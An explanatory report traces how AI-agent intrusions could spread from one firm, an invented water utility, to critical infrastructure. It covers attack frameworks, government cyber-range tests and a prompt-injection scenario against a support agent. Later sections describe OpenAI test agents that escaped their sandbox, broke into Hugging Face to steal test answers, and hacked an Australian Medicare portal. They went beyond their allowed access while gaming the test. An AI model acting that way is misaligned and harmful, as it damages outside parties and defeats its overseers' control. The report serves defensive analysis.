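# How an AI-run cyberattack on one company could spread to critical national infrastructure

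## What critical infrastructure is, and how one company connects to it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or government, such as power, water, health care, payments and communications. The organisations that run them are called operators. Intruders who target operators, or the companies that serve them, now have AI agents to help them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the results of the last. An intrusion starts at one company, which may not be an operator, and how far the harm spreads depends heavily on that company's connections.

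### What governments count as critical

Congress defined critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the definition is still law. It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates their protection, and its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* page lists 16 sectors.

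The official British definition is a little wider. According to the *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises operators on physical and personnel security, infrastructure is critical if its "loss or compromise" could do major harm to essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. "Compromise" covers a service that still runs but is faulty, such as a water supply with the wrong dose of chlorine.

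Under the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, an essential service is one crucial for vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any asset, network or system that such a service needs. National governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the organisations, public or private, that provide these services. For each candidate, they must assess how badly an incident would disrupt its own service and the other essential services that depend on it. They consider the number of users, the provider's market share, the area affected and whether people could turn to an alternative. The directive covers 11 sectors, according to a European Parliament summary.

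| List | Sectors |
|---|---|
| United States (CISA) | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; defence industry; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; health care and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transport; water and wastewater |
| United Kingdom (NPSA) | Chemicals; civil nuclear; communications; data centres; defence; emergency services; energy; finance; food; government; health; space; transport; water |
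| European Union (European Parliament) | Energy; transport; banking; financial market infrastructure; health; drinking water; waste water; digital infrastructure; public administration; space; food |

NPSA says Britain has 13 critical infrastructure sectors but lists 14. The extra one is probably data centres. *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), from the British technology ministry, DSIT, gave data centres and cloud infrastructure critical status, but as a sub-sector of communications. The UK Government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, sets out a plan to make data infrastructure a regulated sector of its own.

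The EU has a second, longer list for cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts 18 critical sectors under the NIS2 Directive, and the European Commission includes postal services, waste management and social platforms among the businesses the directive covers. A chart of the directive's scope from the CCB, Belgium's cybersecurity authority, has separate entries for cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, so a business that only runs other firms' computers can itself count as critical in the EU.

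Lists like these work better for sectors than for individual sites. The Department of Homeland Security's database of American assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A stricter priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Some states had declined to nominate assets, and several said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a given system failing. Those effects are hard to model because much of the damage may fall on others. When a failure spreads because other services depend on the one that failed, engineers call it a cascading failure.

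Officials have since tried to map the dependencies. CISA drew up 55 "national critical functions", and a 2024 presidential memorandum required its director to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. Britain has a similar exercise. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* describes a common method for recording each essential function, the systems that provide it, the links between those systems, and the organisations that run them.

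Most of those organisations do not belong to the national government. According to an older CISA page, private firms and other levels of government own most American critical infrastructure. The UK Government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) says that private owners hold a "significant proportion" of British critical infrastructure. So a ministry that wants a water company to replace an ageing firewall usually has to persuade the company to pay for it, unless sector laws give the ministry power to insist. It also relies on the company to report a break-in promptly, even when the news will hurt the company's reputation. The Congressional Research Service points out that attacks on companies outside the legal definition of critical infrastructure can still endanger the wider system, because the systems interconnect.

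### One water company and its connections

Take Northmere Water, an invented company that supplies 800,000 people in one region from two treatment works and about sixty pumping stations.

Northmere's office IT, which includes laptops, email, payroll and billing, is much like any other firm's. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. At a treatment works, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water, and a small industrial computer compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump. Staff in a control room watch the figures and can change the target. A fault in the OT can change the water that reaches customers' taps, whereas a fault in the office IT may lose the company money or expose customers' private data.

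Northmere relies on segmentation to keep the office and the works apart, which means dividing networks so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Engineers often picture an industrial network as a stack of layers, with the office at the top and the machinery at the bottom. The separation is rarely complete, because managers want flow figures on their laptops and on-call engineers want to check pumps from home. Northmere's directors believe the separation holds, but assurance would require evidence from audits, tests or monitoring.

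Northmere keeps its email and customer records with a large cloud provider, in a tenant, which is one customer's separate area within a shared service. Both staff and programs have accounts in the tenant. A program's account is called an application identity, and it has permissions that customers have granted to it. Northmere's billing software has one. Three years ago a manager clicked "accept" on a permissions screen, and since then the software has been able to read every customer record and send email in the company's name at any hour, without a person logging in.

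Northmere also has only four IT staff, and they go home at six. A managed service provider, a company that runs other organisations' IT remotely, looks after the servers. To do that, it holds administrator accounts at Northmere, as it does at a hospital group and three local councils.

These are the company's main outside connections:

| Outside party | What it can reach inside Northmere | What Northmere loses if it stops working |
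|---|---|---|
| Billing software supplier | Customer records and email, through the application identity; any machine that installs its updates | Bills and payment reminders |
| Cloud provider | The shared systems on which the tenant runs | Email, records and repair schedules |
| Managed service provider | Office servers, with administrator rights | Night cover and help with repairs |
| Pump maker with remote access | The controllers of its own pumps, through a maintenance connection | Quick diagnosis of faults |
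| Bank | Very little; it handles payment files | Wages and payments to suppliers, within days |
| Power grid | Nothing in Northmere's computers | Pumping, almost at once, except at sites with generators |

The middle column measures access and the right-hand column measures dependence, and a party can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, the grid cannot access Northmere's computers, but its failure would disrupt Northmere soonest. The water would keep running without the billing supplier, even though that supplier can read records on 800,000 people.

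A downstream organisation is exposed to a breach at another organisation because it uses that organisation's products, services or connections. Northmere is downstream of every party in the table. The organisations downstream of Northmere include hospitals, a brewery, and a power station that takes its cooling water from the mains. The grid and the water company can therefore each be downstream of the other, which is one reason it is so difficult to map neatly who depends on whom.

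### From one break-in to a lost service

An intrusion that begins in one company and ends in the loss of a public service typically passes through four links:

1. Entry into one company. An intruder signs in to the billing supplier with an employee's stolen password.
2. Movement inside it. The intruder goes on from that first account to others, which specialists call lateral movement, and reaches the account that controls the supplier's connections to its customers.
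3. Crossing into other organisations. Through those connections the intruder gets into Northmere, and perhaps into fifty other utilities that bought the same software.
4. Loss of a service. Something the public relies on stops, or is no longer safe to use.

Defenders can stop an attack at any step between the first company and critical infrastructure. Cutting off a compromised account, machine or network before the intrusion spreads is called containment. We can also infer little about one step from evidence about the previous one. For example, an agent that gets into a software company in an hour hasn't yet shown that it can tamper with a water plant's chlorine pumps.

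Some made-up numbers help to show why volume matters all the same. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-ten chance at each link. Then one attempt in ten thousand goes the whole way. If AI agents let the same intruder try a hundred times as many companies, the expected number of complete chains rises a hundredfold, although no single defence has become any weaker. (The real odds are surely not independent. Fifty utilities with the same supplier share the same weak point, so failures would tend to arrive in clusters.)

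A service can also fail without the intruder crossing into its operator's network. If the intruder scrambled the dispatch system at the firm that makes Northmere's treatment chemicals, deliveries would stop and the works would use up their ten days of stock. The same could happen if the chemical firm discovered the intruder and shut down its own systems to contain the damage. Segmenting Northmere's network would not help in either case, but a larger store of chemicals or a second supplier would.

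### Data access, control and loss of service

The word "breach" covers outcomes of very different gravity, and news reports often run them together. Three need separating, and Northmere can supply an example of each:

- Data access: an intruder copies customers' names and bank details.
- Control of a system: an intruder is able to change the chlorine target at a treatment works.
- Loss of a service: a town of 40,000 has no safe tap water.

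Each of these can happen without the others. An intruder could control the dosing system for months without changing anything. If the chemical firm's lorries were stranded, the town would lose its water even with no intruder in Northmere's systems. Data access can be a step towards control if the stolen files include passwords or network plans, but sometimes it is only theft.

The legal definitions only roughly match these outcomes. The American statute refers to incapacity or destruction, so it mainly covers loss. CISA's later wording for national critical functions adds "corruption", and the British definition includes "compromise". Both terms cover an intruder who uses control of a working service to make it unsafe. The theft of Northmere's customer records would be serious for 800,000 people, but it would not, on its own, interrupt the water supply.

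### Where a hostile agent can come from

The most familiar source is an attacker who directs agents at a target. CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for software that directs one or more AI agents to carry out a cyberattack or an authorised security test. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, attackers with these frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, or whether any of them gave attackers control of equipment or interrupted a service. The alert is strong evidence that agents now take part in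 attacks on operators, but much weaker evidence of how far those attacks got.

An agent can also do harm when no attacker has sent it. AI developers test how well their models can hack by giving an agent a practice network to break into. If the developer has overlooked a route from that network to the internet, the agent may attack real machines belonging to strangers as it pursues its goal. The developer may not know that anyone has been attacked.

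The agent may also belong to the organisation that is harmed. Say Northmere sets up an agent to answer customers' emails and lets it look up their accounts. A stranger sends an email with instructions buried in the text, and the agent follows them as if they came from Northmere and replies with another household's records. A dishonest employee could get the same result by asking the agent. The intruder can skip the entry link because Northmere has already given the agent access, and the activity may look like ordinary work to anyone reading the logs.

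The difference matters most when somebody has to stop the agent. Northmere can switch off its own agent, and a developer can halt a runaway test once it notices the problem. Northmere can't shut down an attacker's framework, which may be running on rented machines in another country, so it can only disconnect the systems the agent has already reached.

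## How AI agents carry out an intrusion, and how capable tests show them to be

Those rented machines run an agentic offensive framework, which has a planner, a set of hacking tools and a connection to a language model that picks the next move. The tools are common off-the-shelf security programs, according to Faisal in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), so almost the only new part is what the model does with their output.

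### The working loop

A person gives an AI framework a goal in ordinary language. The framework splits the goal into steps, runs the tools and uses the results to choose its next step, working against many targets at once, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). ARTEX has drawn the most attention of these frameworks. It hands the steps to specialised agents, which turn them into machine commands, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026).

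Suppose somebody points such a framework at Northmere Water and asks for its customer records. The run might go like this:

1. The planner breaks the goal into jobs, such as listing every Northmere system that is visible from the internet and checking each one for known faults.
2. Several agents take a job each and work at the same time.
3. The agents read what comes back. Most attempts fail, and the agents try again with small changes. One of them finds a password in a file on an old portal for contractors.
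4. The planner hands out new jobs that use the password, and the cycle starts again.

An ordinary vulnerability scanner can manage the first two steps. It then prints a list of possible faults, and somebody has to read the list, decide which faults matter and try them. That used to be the slow part, and the model now does it. It also leaves traces in the victim's logs. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, lists very fast decisions, failed requests that come back altered almost at once, and the use of newly discovered passwords. (The notice says "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term for AI, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).)

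The contractors' portal is a typical way in. According to the FBI, ARTEX is good at finding weak points in systems that get less attention than a company's main website, such as supplier portals, old services and sales tools. A human intruder with a week to spend would probably skip most of them, but an agent can check them all for very little money. According to the December notice, these attacks combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrator control. So a fault that Northmere's last security review rated "low" could still help an attacker reach the servers.

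Attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed, Zorz writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), and the FBI expects the traffic to set off alarms. But the intruder may have finished before anyone has organised a response.

### What people still do

In the campaigns that investigators have documented so far, humans picked the targets and oversaw the runs, according to The Hacker News. People also have to pay for a model and decide whether to sell what the agents find, use it for spying or demand a ransom. Faisal, citing the NCSC's findings, reports that some attacks leave a foothold that a person may then take over by hand.

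It is less clear how much supervision a run needs. The FBI says that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction after the objective is set, and that people with little technical expertise can run complex operations against several targets at once. Its December notice offers some support for this, reporting that some ARTEX traffic carries the word "artex" in the label that software uses to identify itself to a website. Leaving the label unchanged suggests that some operators are unskilled or careless, because it is easy to change and other attackers replace it with friendly words such as "authorized".

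### How the tools spread

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that was largely automated using Claude. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The operators had to check Claude's results, partly because some of the passwords it reported did not work. The group relied on Anthropic accounts, so the company could see the activity and close the accounts.

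Frameworks reduce that dependence. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), from the security firm Tenable, groups seven incidents that occurred between November 2025 and August 2026. Some were attacks, and others were AI systems escaping their test environments. The cluster includes a campaign against Taiwan and an extortion group called JADEPUFFER, which got in through a company's AI workflow platform and then held databases to ransom.

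ARTEX appeared in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its developer, who used the name Autumn-27, said it was for authorised security tests. Attackers adopted it within weeks, and the FBI traces malicious use to at least August. The developer took the code down on 8 October and has denied responsibility for crimes others committed with it, according to Greig, in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

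The removal achieved little, because copies were already circulating and a commercial version also existed. The Hacker News reports one count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. On the attacker-controlled copies that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially the cheap Flash versions of DeepSeek. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability and price, and to the lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the job as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin quotes the NCSC as similarly pointing to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API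 resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's servers.

Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make it work. An attacker who runs one on private machines has no account for a developer to close. University of Toronto researchers have built an experimental worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on an open model. Governments have started to test open models for this reason. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American evaluation of a Chinese model, which began before the model's planned open release in July. Kimi is one of the model families that ARTEX users can plug in.

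Attackers have options besides ARTEX, and CISA names four: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google saw Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies and found that it could go from a single internet address to the attacker's final objective. If a developer withdraws one tool, an attacker can quickly switch to another.

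### Tests on practice networks

Real incidents are a poor guide to how capable AI agents are, because victims rarely publish what happened and nobody keeps a proper count of failed attacks. Controlled tests provide some of the missing evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent can attack without hurting anyone.

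One of AISI's attack simulations, called The Last Ones, reproduces an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then urged organisations to get the "cybersecurity basics" right, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, so models from two developers have now shown this ability.

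AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the newest model.

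| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12; the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing |

Zero Energy is much better evidence about real companies because it has no planted route. When the designers of a range have hidden a trail of mistakes, an agent can count on the trail being there and only has to find it. There is no guarantee of such a trail at Northmere. In Zero Energy the models found weaknesses that the designers had not meant to leave, as intruders normally have to do.

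GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on the same network, Zero Energy. Twelve is a small sample, but if the model's true success rate on that network were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. A company with a different network layout might be much harder or much easier to attack.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and no security team was watching. Thesis9 reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so its time of 5 hours 18 minutes is probably slightly shorter than it would otherwise have been.

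The missing security team seems the most important of these. Agents' activity is easy to notice, and a range without defenders removes the main risk that creates, which is being caught and stopped. Defences have sometimes held in real attacks. The FBI records that security software on the machines blocked attempts to move on to the servers that manage a whole network's accounts. AISI's result is therefore little guide to how a run would go against a company with good monitoring and somebody awake to act on it, but plenty of companies have neither. If a run of that length started at Northmere at 7 pm, after the IT staff had gone home, it would finish at about 12:20 am, and the company would depend on its managed service provider's night cover to stop it.

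At $50 a run, trying a hundred companies costs $5,000, which an ordinary criminal gang could easily afford. Failed runs also cost money, and a real target may take longer, so the total could be several times higher. It would still be much less than the wages of a skilled human team.

AISI tested two of OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off, while most of the attackers the FBI has observed were using cheap Chinese models. The range results therefore don't show what attackers can do today with the tools they have. They look more like a forecast of what attackers will be able to do, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly open models catch up and how well the developers of closed models keep criminals from using them. Zero Energy is also a corporate network, despite its name. AISI has separate industrial ranges that simulate the control of physical equipment.

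### What the field reports count

The government warnings contain few numbers. CISA's alert refers to "numerous incidents" without giving a count, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved. The Hacker News points out that the alert also does not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. Greig mentions the alert alongside recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and others, but does not link any of those breaches to a particular framework.

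The FBI's November notice covers only ARTEX and lists energy, health care, telecommunications and finance among the targeted sectors. Its December notice covers AI-driven attacks in general since at least October and adds law enforcement. According to Skinner, the December notice names no victims and announces no arrests. "Targeted" is a weak term, since it includes organisations that an agent probed for only a few seconds before giving up.

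KIberblick's *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (2026) reports that Canada has confirmed break-ins to government networks. Canadian officials also handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours, according to Greig.

More exact figures exist for particular campaigns and tools, though each measures something narrower than a headline would suggest.

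| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 organisations targeted, nine with malware planted (The Hacker News, citing the security firm CrowdStrike) | One October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China, which used ARTEX | Intrusions that needed no malware |
| About 67,000 people (FBI) | People whose personal data attackers took from South Korean financial institutions | Whether any bank's services stopped |
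| More than 2,250 tenants (The Hacker News, citing Microsoft) | Customers' cloud areas that agents tried to sign in to after a breach at the supplier ConnectWise | How many sign-ins worked |
| 8,427 consoles (The Hacker News) | ARTEX control panels visible from the internet over almost six months | Hidden consoles, and who was running each one; some belong to researchers |
| 30 to 100% more breaches than last year (Greig, citing Reuters) | Breaches seen by incident response firms over one month | AI's share of the increase, and victims who never called a firm |

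The Vapor Panda figures are the most useful, because they give both the number of attempts and the number of successes. The group planted malware in nine of more than 200 attempts, or under 5%, which suggests that most of the targets, which included foreign ministries on several continents, kept it out or at least stopped it short. Nine footholds from one campaign are still valuable to a spy agency, and it loses very little when an attempt fails. The true success rate may be higher, since an intruder who signs in with a stolen password can read a ministry's email without planting malware.

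The FBI first wrote that the ConnectWise breach "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Six days later, the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted had "attempted sign-ins" instead. Anyone who quoted the first version may therefore have reported thousands of break-ins that never happened.

Britain's assessment changed over the autumn. On 22 September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described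 "a marked rise" that had begun in September. If the later account is right, the increase was under way for weeks before officials could see it. Victims take time to notice an intrusion and longer to report it, so such a lag is normal and the latest count is likely to be too low.

In the same assessment, Faisal reports that some of the attacks caused downtime. This could mean anything from a council's website going offline for an hour to something much worse, and the agents may not have intended it, since a burst of automated requests can crash a fragile server. The finding shows that agent-driven attacks have gone beyond data theft, but not that any of them interrupted power or water.

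### Faster, or different in kind?

US and UK officials agree that AI has made attacks faster without changing the techniques. CISA said this in its alert, and the NCSC, quoted by Martin, found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also expects gains in speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what hostile actors want, according to its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

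The agencies' view is probably right for most incidents up to November, since they have seen many more cases than anyone else. It is also useful in practice, because if the weaknesses are old, the defences against them are too, and a company can protect itself without waiting for a new invention.

At least one framework, though, may have gone after a vulnerability that was not already known. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers appeared to have used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw with no patch because its maker does not yet know about it, while breaking into universities in Asia. Greig describes this as an allegation. There is little doubt that AI can find such flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks, and the model has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier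 in artificial intelligence*.

Google reported in November 2026 that an AI system had turned security patches into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. This finding is harder to fit into the agencies' account. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. Skilled attackers have built exploits this way by hand for decades. Under the agencies' definition, this is an old technique aimed at a known vulnerability, so using AI for it changes only the tempo.

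That definition is too coarse to show how much AI has changed what attackers can do. "Exploiting a flaw in a public website" covers both a ten-year-old bug and one discovered that day. A list of techniques built from such categories would look the same whether AI had made attackers slightly quicker or had given thousands of amateurs the skills of a specialist. Slightly quicker attackers would be a nuisance, but amateurs with specialist skills would be able to attack targets that had been beyond them, such as a water company.

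Greater speed can also let an attack succeed where it would once have failed, if the attacker becomes faster than the defender. Say Northmere installs updates on the first Sunday of each month. When skilled people needed several weeks to build an exploit from a patch, that schedule kept the company mostly safe. If a machine can build one in an afternoon, the company is exposed for most of the month, even though the patch, the flaw and the technique are the same.

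The NCSC itself has moved some way towards this view. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, the NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours, and it also asked them to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The November assessment covered attacks that had already happened, while the December post looks ahead from a test, so the two don't contradict each other. But a company reassured in November that the weaknesses were familiar would have been wrong to leave its update schedule unchanged. For Northmere, patching within hours would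 mean giving up its monthly Sunday schedule and probably paying someone to be on call.

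## The 2026 intrusions by AI developers' own agents

Unlike the agents in AISI's simulations, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI in July 2026 broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, datasets and small applications for developers. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so the intrusion is useful for studying how far a breach by AI agents could spread.

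### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face noticed the intruder through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several alerts that might have been dismissed as noise turned out to be connected. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

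Staff first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models to work out what had happened. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face then published a longer technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes. Investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions from 9 to 13 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach), the agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere and about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It concluded that the whole intrusion was the agents' attempt to cheat on their test by stealing the answers.

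### The test the agents were taking

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit faults in software. With the usual safeguards switched off, OpenAI was using it to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

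Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. The agents left one another notes through an internal service, and these grew into a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. From 8 July, they escaped their test environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI's training had encouraged this sort of behaviour. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but instead got into the place where the program was stored and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded the copy. OpenAI also found that agents probed off-limits parts of their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

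| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet and took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud service, to use as a base | |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset | |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one machine | |
| 12 July | Collected database passwords and other keys; downloaded a private file of test material | |
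| 13 July | Copied private source code and proposed a change to it | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, source unknown |
| 19 July | Took over more machines inside OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | The companies matched the stolen credentials |
| 21 July | | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

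The agents began with 14 access tokens that people had left exposed. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and each of these allowed its holder to change files on Hugging Face. The agents then uploaded datasets built to exploit flaws in the servers that process them. Some datasets made a server reveal secrets that gave access to far more than that server, and others made it run the agents' commands. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours.

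OpenAI counted 41 live servers that ran the agents' code. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network, staff messaging system and production databases, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer data they read were technical records of search queries and five datasets that appear to be linked to the test.

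So the agents had both data access and control, but neither company reports that Hugging Face's service stopped. The clearest loss of service was at OpenAI, where on 4 July, before the break-in, the agents sent so much traffic to an internal software store that it became unavailable, though nothing suggests they intended this.

### Why it took OpenAI until 20 July

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage of 4 July, responders found that agents had given themselves administrator rights over the software store. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance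 of the message board.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems six days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Agents were still active inside OpenAI on 19 July, when they read 956 stored secrets belonging to the company. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, blocked the test altogether on 20 July, and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It says its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI built the monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so the attack is an easy test of it.

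OpenAI also brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which produced a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the June decision to let the test continue was outside their scope.

### Other places the agents reached

OpenAI's first account gave few details, and Forlini (2026) contrasted it with Hugging Face's timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI said at the end of July that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services.

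The August report describes two outside footholds at length. At Modal, the agents took over an application that one customer had left open to anyone, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. At a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", they used one customer's account to store stolen credentials and attack files. Each customer had something useful that the agents could reach, though neither was a target. A small firm with no connection to AI could be in the same position.

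Outside researchers then found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI already knew and said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a group called the Nightingale collective had identified more websites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had posted messages or shared data with one another. OpenAI has acknowledged the DseWiki episode, but the researchers inferred its link to the other sites from traces the agents left. That inference doesn't establish that these were the same agents that entered Hugging Face.

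### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system by then. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that on 19 June the agent then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

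Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent took both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted anything or left itself a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

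The agent gained access to data and, briefly, limited control of a server that publishes statistics. Nobody has reported that it reached the systems that pay patients and doctors. Three other government systems were "potentially compromised", according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, but it is unclear whether any agent got into them.

News of the breach travelled slowly:

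- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email.

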